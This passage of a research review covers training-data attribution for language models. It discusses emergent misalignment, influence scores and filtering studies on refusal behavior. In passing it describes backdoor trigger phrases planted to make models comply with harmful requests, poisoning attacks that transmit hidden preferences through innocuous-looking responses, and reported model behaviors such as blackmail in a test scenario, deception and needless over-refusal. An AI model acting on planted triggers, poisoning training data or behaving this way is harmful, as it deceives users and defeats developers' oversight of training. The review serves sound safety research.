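The human-written documents mostly made the models incoherent, while the synthetic pairs produced misalignment without much loss of coherence. Pairs based on one Gemma model's documents also produced misalignment in the other. The subject matter contributed, since synthetic pairs based on random documents led to only 4.0 percent misaligned replies. But the experiment can't show whether the synthetic pairs worked better because they read like an assistant's answers or because a language model wrote them.

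A related experiment without training points toward the first explanation. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice into a Gemini model's prompt and then asked it unrelated questions. When the advice appeared as documents, under 1 percent of the replies were misaligned. When the same advice appeared as an assistant's previous answers, the rate was about 30 percentage points higher. Several other models showed no such difference.

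These results make it hard to blame a source text. A page about a villain can activate a harmful feature without having helped create it, or even having been in the model's training data. The pretraining data of these four models are not public, so Vetter and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's instead. If a developer later rewrites the page as an assistant's answer, the harm depends partly on that rewriting, which the page's author had nothing to do with.

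The failure of the human-written documents doesn't rule them out as a cause of misalignment either. Fine-tuning a finished chat model on 1,000 web pages is very different from training on them among trillions of words during pretraining, when the model first learns what villains are like. The proper test would be to pretrain models with and without such pages, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford.

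### What a single misalignment rate hides

All these studies reduce misalignment to one number, usually the share of replies that a judge scores below some cutoff. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same replies in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 percent of its coherent replies counted as misaligned. The rates in the TAME and Vetter experiments are in this range, so their absolute size means little. Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the judge and cutoff stay the same.

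A more basic problem is that models can be misaligned in different ways. EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues introduced, measures eight behaviors separately: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility toward humans, and help with weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out test questions from the same domain as the training data and compares each model with itself before fine-tuning:

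shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deceptive replies rise from 60 to 72 percent, the shift is 0.12/0.4 = 0.3.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each, giving 104 fine-tuned models. The usual misalignment rate, based on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, predicted the average shift in behavior well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates, their shifts typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behavior, four times what chance would produce. Averaged across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on wrong math answers both gave a rate of zero, but the insecure code produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination and the wrong math answers a shift of 0.31 in deception.

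Averaged over the 13 datasets, no model's refusal rate changed by more than about 6 points, even though some other behaviors changed a great deal. An attribution study that used refusal as its target function could therefore miss most of emergent misalignment. EMERGE's smaller differences are uncertain because it has only one training run per combination and also relies on judge models.

This limits what we can conclude from the scores for bad advice. Paulo and colleagues' target function combines every kind of misaligned reply, so an example that mainly teaches deception could get a low score if few of the 44 questions prompt deceptive replies. Likewise, when Masud and Parvez left out certain tokens, they may have prevented openly harmful advice but not lies. Researchers could test this by replacing the general judge with one that scores only deception, recomputing the influence scores,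 and checking whether the same career advice still ranks at the top.

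## Does removing or rewriting high-scoring examples change the behavior?

An attribution score predicts how a model would behave after training on different data. The retraining test is the most decisive check of that prediction. Researchers remove or rewrite the high-scoring examples, train the model again, and measure whether the behavior changes. Without this test, high-scoring examples can look convincing just because they share a topic with the behavior, and a word search would also find many examples like that.

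The test needs controls because almost any change to the training data shifts behavior a little. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with bad financial advice, even removing examples at random lowered misalignment by about 5 points. Removing the examples a method selects therefore has to change the behavior more than removing an equally large random set. Ideally, the random set also contains the same type of examples, so that refusals are compared with other refusals.

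Training is also random, so one run per condition isn't enough. In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of random numbers. They could change a model's favorite animal by leaving out of the loss the numbers that, according to influence scores, worked against the animal they wanted. But the best numbers to leave out varied between random seeds, and even between orderings of the same data, so scores that are accurate for one training run can be useless for another. The problem is probably milder when the data has meaningful content, since scores for bad advice agreed fairly well between runs.

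Deleting an example moves every later example to a different place in training, so the new run differs in the order of its data as well as in the missing example. Setting the example's weight to zero instead keeps the order fixed, which makes the comparison cleaner. The result then describes only that order, so the best design repeats the comparison with several orders.

Someone who has only the finished model can't retrain it from the start. For this case, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the model further and averaging the results. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, not how the model would have turned out without that example.

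### Searching for a known cause

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) planted causes in fine-tuning data and checked whether the scores could be used to identify them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They compared plain gradient similarity, two methods that approximate the inverse Hessian (LiSSA and DataInf), and the similarity of the model's internal representations.

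The first task used training sets that mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. The harmful examples clearly caused Llama to comply with harmful requests, since it complied with 0.5 percent of them after training on harmless data alone and 90 percent after training on a mixture. When half the data was harmful, every method usually ranked a harmful example first. The table shows how often each method did so with 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, where random choice would succeed 8 percent of the time.

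| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 96.0% |

For a reply about insider trading, DataInf's top example was advice on recycling paper, and LiSSA's was an explanation of linear regression. On Llama, LiSSA and gradient similarity scored far below chance, which suggests a bias rather than noise. Perhaps a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked at the top of nearly every list. Representation similarity was much better at picking its first example than at finding the whole group. Harmful examples made up only 51 percent of its top 20 for Llama and 16 percent for Mistral.

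The second task was to match test questions with training examples of the same kind. The gradient-based methods ranked a correct match first at least 94 percent of the time for arithmetic, but only 27 to 44 percent for recognizing emotions. In the third task, hidden trigger phrases made the model comply with harmful requests, and the methods had to find training examples with the same trigger. The gradient-based methods did so 72 to 82 percent of the time with one trigger and 16 to 43 percent with five. Representation similarity scored at least 88 percent on all of these tests.

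These two tasks are weaker evidence, because an example of the same kind isn't necessarily the one that taught the model, and a method can find triggers just by matching text. The only retraining check was to train new models on the examples each method selected. Representation similarity selected better data for emotions and grammar, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

Zhe Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failures:

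- **Approximation error.** They argue that the Hessian of a large model has few directions with any real curvature, so after damping its inverse is close to a constant times the identity matrix. The score then reduces to gradient similarity.
- **Uncertain convergence.** The formula assumes that training has finished, but the accuracy of the scores was unstable from one checkpoint to the next.
- **A mismatch between parameters and behavior.** Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters equally far from the original, by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data destroyed its refusals.

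The second cause agrees with what Bae and colleagues found in smaller networks. The other two arguments are less convincing. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, damping of 0.1 gives the steep direction an inverse of about 0.1, while the identity approximation would give 10. Having few steep directions doesn't help if the gradients lie mostly along them. An influence score also multiplies the parameters' movement by the gradient of the target function, so two shifts of equal length can have very different scores.

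Still, the harmful-data result is a serious failure on an easy problem. It applies most directly to small LoRA fine-tuning runs and to these approximations, since the study didn't test EK-FAC.

### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

A removal test can fail because the scores picked the wrong examples or because deleting them is too weak a change. Luo and colleagues separated these two explanations. They used EK-FAC to score SFT data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behavior was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

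Luo and colleagues selected 2.5 percent of the data from each end of the ranking. They called the highest-scoring examples "helpful" and the lowest-scoring ones "harmful", referring only to the predicted effect on declining to answer. They then deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. One "harmful" example asks whether two pieces of music are similar, and the original response confidently compares them. The rewritten response would decline to answer. A second version of the rewriting instead encouraged the model to answer. They also made the same changes to random sets and kept the data order fixed.

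Deleting or doubling the high-scoring examples had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the behavior in the wrong direction. Giving them weights other than zero or two didn't produce a regular pattern either. Rewriting the same examples moved all four models in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. Rewriting "helpful" examples often had a large effect early in training that then faded, while the effect of rewriting "harmful" ones could keep growing.

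The influence formula itself suggests why rewriting is stronger. If deleting an example changes the target function by −score/N, replacing its response changes it by about

[score of new response − score of old response]/N

Suppose a refusal the model has already learned scores 1, and a compliant answer to the same prompt, to which the model gives very low probability, scores −30. Deleting the refusal changes the target by −1/N, and rewriting it as the compliant answer changes the target by −31/N. These numbers are invented, and the formula is unreliable for changes this large. But scores did shift in this way when Luo and colleagues recomputed them for responses rewritten to decline, and the scores of the "harmful" examples changed sign.

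They then repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with OLMo2-7B. The table shows the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The model scored 0.841 without any change.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
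| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught refusal did less damage than deleting random ones. Doubling the supposed refusal examples lowered the score, while doubling the supposedly harmful ones raised it. These differences are small, and with a few hundred test prompts, a score can easily move by 0.02 by chance. Neither deletion nor doubling probably had much effect.

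Rewriting examples to comply had a large effect, but rewriting a random 2.5 percent of the data produced about half of it. Random rewriting lowered the score by 0.21, and choosing "helpful" examples instead lowered it by another 0.215. The advantage of choosing examples also depends on the test. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 with the chosen examples and to 0.346 with random ones, so the choice hardly mattered. The ranking contains information about refusal, though less than comparing 0.825 with 0.416 would suggest.

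Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model needlessly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, probably because their target function covered refusals of every kind. But rewriting the same examples as compliant answers, which should have reduced over-refusal, lowered the score to exactly the same value. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, teaching refusal raised the score from 0.644 to 0.764, and teaching compliance lowered it to 0.288. Over-refusal can't explain this whole pattern. The model may have learned stock replies from the rewriting templates, and the graders may have marked them down.

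The change was better targeted for unanswerable questions. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question used in the target function, while rewriting random examples improved performance more broadly on other kinds.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a probe would choose equally good examples, using it to select the training examples with the strongest internal signal of unanswerability. Rewriting these examples to encourage answers worked about as well as rewriting those chosen by influence scores. Rewriting them to decline had much less effect, probably because many of the responses already declined. The influence scores found more examples with relevant prompts and responses that rewriting could still change.

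### Filtering 25,000 examples

Rosser and Lee tested removal on ordinary fine-tuning data, where nobody had planted a cause. Their July 2026 study started from Olmo 3 7B as it was after mid-training, the last part of pretraining. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the SFT data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. They chose seven behaviors that seemed to appear during this fine-tuning:

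- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they scored every example with EK-FAC, a probe, a judge model, and a method based on Goodfire's activation vectors. They then removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent of examples, retrained the model, and asked it 100 questions.

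Filtering generally did no better than random removal, except for refusal. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained "valid" near a word like "feelings" or "concern", but removing the highest-scoring 10 percent of examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. Filtering with a probe seemed to stop the model from referring to ethical frameworks, but that model had largely failed to become an assistant and scored like the original model on every other behavior too.

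Rosser and Lee also trained on coding problems alone, and all the behaviors except refusal still appeared, although the formatting and the validation of feelings were weaker. When they added back the examples that the judge and the probe had ranked in the top 25 percent for refusal, the refusals returned. Together with the removal test, this is good evidence that those examples taught the model to refuse.

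The control experiment with bad financial advice shows that the methods work when the cause is concentrated. EK-FAC removed 71 percent of the bad advice and activation vectors removed 68 percent but, puzzlingly, misalignment fell to 12.2 percent with EK-FAC and to 6.1 percent with activation vectors. The share of bad data a filter removes is evidently a poor guide to how much the behavior will change.

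The main experiment has important limits. By the judge's standard, only 49 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable, compared with 98 percent for the fully trained Olmo 3. Commenters objected that the claim in the study's title, that filtering works much worse than one would expect, is too broad because the experiments concern fine-tuning and not pretraining. They also pointed out that mid-training includes data much like the SFT data, so some of the examples responsible for the behavior may have been in mid-training data, where the filter was not applied.

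Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markers from training documents and found that the model used bold in just as many answers. A commenter who attempted a quick replication with Claude found that deleting the markers does reduce the use of bold if one chooses the right documents, not just the coding ones. Before fine-tuning, the model used bold 69 percent of the time in the replication, compared with 29 percent in the study, possibly because the questions or the prompt format differed. If the higher number is right, fine-tuning taught much less of this behavior than the study assumed, and a filter had less to remove. The commenter cautioned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

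### Replacing responses instead of dropping prompts

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) found a similar gap between deleting examples and replacing them in an experiment on Gemini. It examined three odd behaviors: expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

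The researchers trained a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the model acquired both the blackmail behavior and the doubts about the year. It largely didn't when trained on the original Olmo responses, which came from other models, so the responses mattered more than the prompts for these two behaviors. Negative emotion, however, was lower with Olmo's prompts than with Gemini's own SFT data, whichever model wrote the responses.

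They then looked for the examples responsible for the doubts and the blackmail. For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubts about the year. Dropping the 734 prompts instead had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

When the prompts were missing, the model apparently learned how to handle dates from the rest of Gemini's responses. It learned something different from Olmo's responses. Google DeepMind concludes that attribution by removal works for behaviors that depend on a few examples but fails when any large enough part of the data would produce the behavior.

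### Traits spread thinly across a dataset

Sometimes no individual example shows the behavior. In 2025, Anthropic described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's unrelated output. For example, a student learned to prefer owls from number sequences written by a teacher that preferred owls. This worked only when both models started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found in two open models that a single vector added to the activations carries the trait. Each response could therefore contain a faint trace of the vector without mentioning owls.

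*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an attack that also works between different models, including GPT-4.1. The attacker instructs the teacher to favor something, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and has it answer ordinary prompts. Even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker altered the data can't filter out the effect, and paraphrasing every response with another model doesn't stop it.

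Researchers disagree about why. In the discussion of Rosser and Lee's study, one of the attack's developers suggested that the data strengthens a whole persona through features spread across the text in ways people can't interpret. The study's side thought subtle meaning was the more likely explanation, so a real expert on Catholicism might notice that every response leans slightly toward it. A very careful judge could find such examples only if the second explanation is right.

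*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used this attack to test attribution methods. Each poisoned response has a clean counterpart that the same teacher generated without the instruction, so replacing one with the other changes little besides the poisoning. The paper's method, GradDiff, identifies the planted trait without needing it specified in advance. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, GradDiff's labels included devotional language for Catholicism and British spelling for the United Kingdom.

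The summary also gives results for replacing examples. The datasets had 4,000 poisoned responses, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. SwapMagic is the study's new method, and MAGIC is the older method, which differentiates through the whole training run. The table shows how often the student mentioned the planted subject.

| How the examples were chosen | 1% of poisoned data replaced with clean | 50% of clean data replaced with poisoned |
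|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| Judge | 54% | 5% |
| Random | 61% | 0% |

With all the data poisoned, the rate was 63 percent. If the summary is accurate, replacing about 40 responses halved the effect, and a random half of the poison had no effect. The trait would then be much less evenly spread than it looks to a reader, and the scores would reveal a concentration that a judge mostly misses.

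However, this test is unusually easy because it is small enough for methods that follow the entire training run, and every bad response already has a clean replacement. Barlark reports that preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed.

### Why filtering works in some studies and fails in others

Redundancy explains part of the disagreement. In the earlier example, 500 near-identical demonstrations raise a model's refusal rate from 40 to 99.6 percent. Suppose a perfect filter removes some of them.

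| Demonstrations removed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99.3% |
| 125 | 98.6% |
| 250 | 95.1% |
| 450 | 63.7% |
| 500 | 40.0% |

The filter has almost no effect until it removes most of the group, so the amount removed matters relative to the group's size. If safety prompts made up about 5 percent of Rosser and Lee's sample, as they do in the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, removing 10 percent could eliminate nearly all the refusals, whereas removing 2.5 percent, as in the OLMo2-7B experiment, would leave many behind. This may be why filtering worked on refusal in one study and not in the other.

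The effect of removing examples also depends on what remains in the data. Removing 8 percent of OLMo 2's preference pairs reduced its harmful responses by 63 percent, probably because many of the remaining pairs favored refusal. When every example is bad advice, removing the worst fifth leaves many others that teach the same behavior. Studies that train only on the selected examples avoid this problem because there are no other examples to produce the behavior. A method can therefore do well when tested by training on the 100 examples it selects, but fail when tested by removing them.

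A disposition the model already had before fine-tuning explains the feelings result better than redundancy does, since so few examples contained the phrase. Almost any assistant data, including coding problems, may bring out a general assistant character that validates feelings and presents both sides. Rosser and Lee found some support for this when they started the mid-trained model's answers with "Okay". For several behaviors, this alone closed the gap with the fine-tuned model, but it didn't make the model refuse more. When they instead fine-tuned the model from before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for feelings. They still suspect that fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings to some extent, so this explanation is incomplete.

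Poor attribution scores are probably a smaller part of the problem. Better scores would help in cases like the 20 harmful examples that gradient methods missed. But for most of the behaviors Rosser and Lee studied, a judge, a probe and EK-FAC all failed, as we would expect if no small group of examples was responsible.

Replacing responses is more likely to change a behavior than deleting them. But, like swapping preference labels, it gives weaker evidence about where the behavior came from. Rewriting a random 2.5 percent of OLMo2-7B's data lowered its HarmBench score by a quarter, even though those examples had no special connection to its refusals.

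## How reliable are attribution scores for large models and pretraining data?

Most retraining tests so far have used fine-tuning data, where researchers can change a few thousand examples and train again. Attribution scores for pretraining data are much harder to check, because nobody planted a known cause in the data and a full rerun would take as much compute as the original. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small models and tasks with a known answer.

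### Training with and without a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues split a pretraining corpus by a property they could detect automatically, such as whether a sentence contains a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They trained one model on the whole corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. When only the first model preferred "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself", that preference probably came from the removed sentences. A good attribution method should rank those sentences among the most influential for that preference.

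The models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. The tests covered four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each query, the researchers scored about 5 million sentences with K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity. They subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong answer from its influence on the right one, the same kind of contrast that helps with refusals. The table compares the best result of the three methods with that of BM25, a standard keyword search.

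| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | Warsaw, capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
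| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

Keyword search does so well on reflexives because the relevant sentences contain words like "himself". Many of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highly were relevant without being exact matches. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronouns go with "boy". For reflexives, models trained on more data drew on more of these related sentences, and their share of exact matches was much lower. Counting only exact matches may therefore understate how well the scores work in large models.

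The results for facts are worse. In the Wikipedia model, only 19 percent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66 percent mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short sentence. The scaling would probably give one-line refusals extra weight too.

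It is also hard to establish the right answer. The published accuracy implies that the full model trained on the mixed corpus got about 113 of the 601 facts that its data supported right. The model trained without the supporting sentences got 52 of these wrong but got about 30 others right. One explanation for the gains is that a model trained on less text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and there was only one random seed, so some of the gains and losses are probably chance. This makes the 35 percent hard to interpret.

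Larger models don't clearly solve the problem. Sindlinger and colleagues cite tests by Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. In those tests, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Refusal may be even harder to trace than the properties Sindlinger and colleagues studied. They deliberately chose properties that seemed to depend on particular sentences, whereas a model's general ability to recognize harmful requests probably comes from many kinds of text.

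### Telling unsafe examples from refusals

The toxicity task in *DATE-LM* is closer to safety, although it uses fine-tuning data. It mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, and each method must rank the unsafe ones first. In a harder version, the ordinary data also include safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The attribution methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

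| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity, direction only | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient similarity, dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Adding refusals hardly affected the best classifiers but greatly lowered the scores of every attribution method. EK-FAC, which *DATE-LM* ran only on models with about a billion parameters, fell from 0.609 to 0.334 on Llama 3.2 1B. The methods ranked many refusals among the unsafe examples, probably because a refusal to explain pipe bombs has the same prompt and subject as an answer that explains them. A developer who deleted the highest-scoring examples would therefore also delete safety training data, as SimpleLoRIF appears to have done with Tulu 3. Subtracting each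 example's similarity to refusals from its score might help, but the task supplies only unsafe examples for comparison.

*DATE-LM* also used the scores to choose fine-tuning data for three tests of knowledge, math and reasoning. Training Llama 3 8B on the examples LESS chose gave accuracies of 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 percent. Training it on random examples gave 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 percent and took about an eleventh of the compute. A weighted form of representation similarity did better than both on two of the tests and matched random selection on math. In pretraining, a simple classifier for educational text did slightly better than every attribution method.

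Gradients did better at tracing facts. *DATE-LM* replaced names in the training text, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that a method couldn't succeed just by matching words. On the 8B model, gradient similarity ranked 63 percent of the relevant examples in its top 50, twice as many as keyword search, but representation similarity did equally well. The gradients clearly captured more than shared words, but they rarely justified their extra computation on these tasks.

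### One example across many training runs

Even a perfect attribution method has to deal with the randomness of training. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Removing an example changes that distribution, and it can do so in more than one way:

change in the mean = E[f without z] − E[f with z]

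change in the variance = Var[f without z] − Var[f with z]

Suppose every model trained with a certain demonstration refuses 90 percent of harmful requests. Without the demonstration, half the models refuse 99 percent and the other half refuse 81 percent. The average is still 90 percent, so an ordinary influence score would be zero, even though the developer can count on a 90 percent refusal rate only when the demonstration is included.

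Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a real case of this in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. They also found handwritten digits that affected the variance much more than the mean and confirmed the effect by retraining, but no comparable result exists for refusals.

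Because of the randomness, testing a claim about one example also takes a great many training runs. If single runs vary with standard deviation s, detecting a difference d between two averages at two standard errors takes about 8s²/d² runs with the example and as many without it. For example, if the log-probability of a refusal has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, detecting an effect of 0.001 from one demonstration takes 2 million runs of each kind. Detecting an effect of 0.5 from a whole group takes eight of each. Giving each pair of runs the same seed can reduce these numbers, but only if the paired runs stay similar.

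The claim that an example made the model refuse is therefore about one particular run, and a score from a single run is weak evidence that the example makes similar models more likely to refuse on average. According to *f-INE* (2025), influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed. *f-INE* proposes scoring an example by how easy it is to distinguish two distributions of gradient similarity, one with the example in the training data and one without it. An example whose effect is hard to distinguish from noise would then get a low score.

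The problem is worse in some settings than in others. Paulo and colleagues' scores for bad advice agreed fairly well between runs, but those runs all started from the same pretrained model, so they probably diverged less than runs pretrained from random parameters would.

### Scoring groups of documents

Averaging scores over many documents reduces the noise. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for the pretraining data of Olmo 3 7B in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* because they considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret. They sorted web documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as literature in a customer-support format. Ai2 describes the full collection of 1.26 billion documents as too many to analyze one by one, so the researchers sampled 5.68 million, with up to 10,000 in each bin.

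They scored the sample with TrackStar for four multiple-choice benchmarks: social reasoning, science reasoning, social-science knowledge, and knowledge of science and math. Each bin's score is the average over its documents and the benchmark's questions. Social reasoning had a very different pattern from the other three. It drew on literature and everyday social life, while the others drew most on documentation and technical text.

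Averaging 10,000 document scores makes the error 100 times smaller if the errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce an error that the documents share. Customer support, FAQs and question-and-answer forums were the highest-scoring formats for social reasoning. Some of this may reflect the style of the benchmark's questions, since Kim and colleagues found that gradient similarity depends more on an answer's form than on its content. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain these high scores, because all four benchmarks use it.

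Literature in a customer-support format was the highest-scoring bin for social reasoning, at 16 standard deviations above the average bin. It isn't obvious what such documents would teach a model about people, so a result like this needs a causal check. Matlin and colleagues trained the base model to forget the highest-scoring documents within a topic, then compared the damage with the damage from forgetting random documents on the same topic.

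| Benchmark | Extra damage from forgetting high-scoring documents |
|---|---|
| Social reasoning | Clear |
| Science and math knowledge | Weak |
| Social-science knowledge | Not significant |
| Science reasoning | None; random documents did slightly more damage |

The scores clearly passed the check on only one of four benchmarks. The check also compared documents within the 24 topics, so it didn't test the 576 bins. Making a model forget documents is a poor substitute for retraining it without them, because the extra training may harm the model in ways that leaving them out would not.

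The same approach could work for refusals, with two complications. First, topic and format don't separate texts where someone declines a request from texts where someone agrees to it, so an auditor would need different groups. Second, Matlin and colleagues took the document gradients from the base model and the question gradients from the fine-tuned chat model, using an approximation that ignores the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. This approximation is riskier for refusal because fine-tuning changes refusal much more directly than it changes knowledge of science.

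### Attribution decay in image models

A single example may show no effect because of noise, but also because the training set is large. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that an example's effect shrinks as the training set grows, which they call attribution decay. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, and asked how much a generated image would change if one image, person or artist had been missing from the training data.

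Retraining for every possible removal would take too long, so they built a model that doesn't need it:

1. Train several diffusion models, each on a different part of the data.
2. Average their predictions to generate an image.
3. To remove an artist, drop every model that saw the artist's work.
4. Generate the image again from the same starting noise.

Each artist's work goes into the training data of a different set of six of the twelve models, so removing the models trained on one artist always leaves at least one model trained on each of the others. Twelve models are enough for 744 artists because there are 924 possible sets of six.

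Dai and Gifford measured the largest change that any single removal could cause. Across 24 of these ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images, this maximum fell as a power of the number of images. It fell whether they removed single images, all images of one person, or all works by one artist. The evidence is weakest for artists because it comes from only two ensembles, which appear to use different art collections.

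They also ruled out two simpler explanations. One was that the ensembles caused the decay, but 1,282 ordinary diffusion models trained from scratch on handwritten digits showed it too. The other was that one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. But when they divided the digits into 96 groups and always removed one whole group, the effect still shrank as the groups grew. This suggests that the remaining data in a larger dataset can more easily replace what was removed.

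Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial models. They extrapolate a long way, from experiments with fewer than 200,000 images to models trained on about a billion. They also average several models, each trained on only part of the data, which may make any one image matter less than it would in an ordinary model. Their control with ordinary models used at most 1,024 images of digits. They acknowledge that large models sometimes generate near-copies of a training image, which one could still attribute to that image.

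Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy in the data causes this decay and that other kinds of models will therefore show it too. This is very plausible for stock refusals, because hundreds of demonstrations teach the same sentence. The effect may be even stronger for text. When Dai and Gifford used images with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training example they removed. A model that always picks the most likely token should likewise repeat a short refusal exactly after most removals.

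The rate of decay probably doesn't carry over, since it differed even between two sets of small grayscale images. One also shouldn't expect decay for information that appears in only a few documents, such as an obscure fact or someone's phone number. In *DATE-LM*, removing a few well-chosen examples changed whether a model repeated a planted falsehood. The result also concerns single units of data, and Dai and Gifford say it doesn't rule out attribution to larger groups.

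### How much data can the methods cover?

Researchers can now score quite large models, but usually on only a small part of what the models learned from.

| Work | Model size (parameters) | Data scored |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | At least 10 million pretraining passages |
| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* | 8 billion | 365 million pretraining passages, over 160 billion tokens |
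| Matlin and colleagues | 7 billion | 5.68 million pretraining documents, 10.5 billion tokens |
| *LoRIF* | 70 billion | 3.8 million SFT examples |
| Reddy and colleagues | 0.6 billion | 939,343 SFT examples |

Computation is no longer the main obstacle for fine-tuning data, as Reddy and colleagues showed by searching all of Tulu 3. *DATE-LM* left EK-FAC out of its 8B tests because the method didn't scale, but Paulo and colleagues have since used it on a 7B model with thousands of examples.

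The largest search covered 160 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining data. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 H200 GPU-hours on a much smaller sample, although that total includes sorting the documents and the forgetting experiments. A sample is enough to estimate the average score of a large bin, but it can easily miss a rare cause. If 500 documents in the collection had influenced the model's refusals, a uniform sample the size of theirs would contain about two of them, with an 11 percent chance of containing none.

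### When the model writes its own training data

Attribution methods normally assume a fixed dataset, which reinforcement learning doesn't have. Removing one reply from training changes the model's parameters, which changes the replies it generates later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this later change as part of an example's influence rather than as noise.

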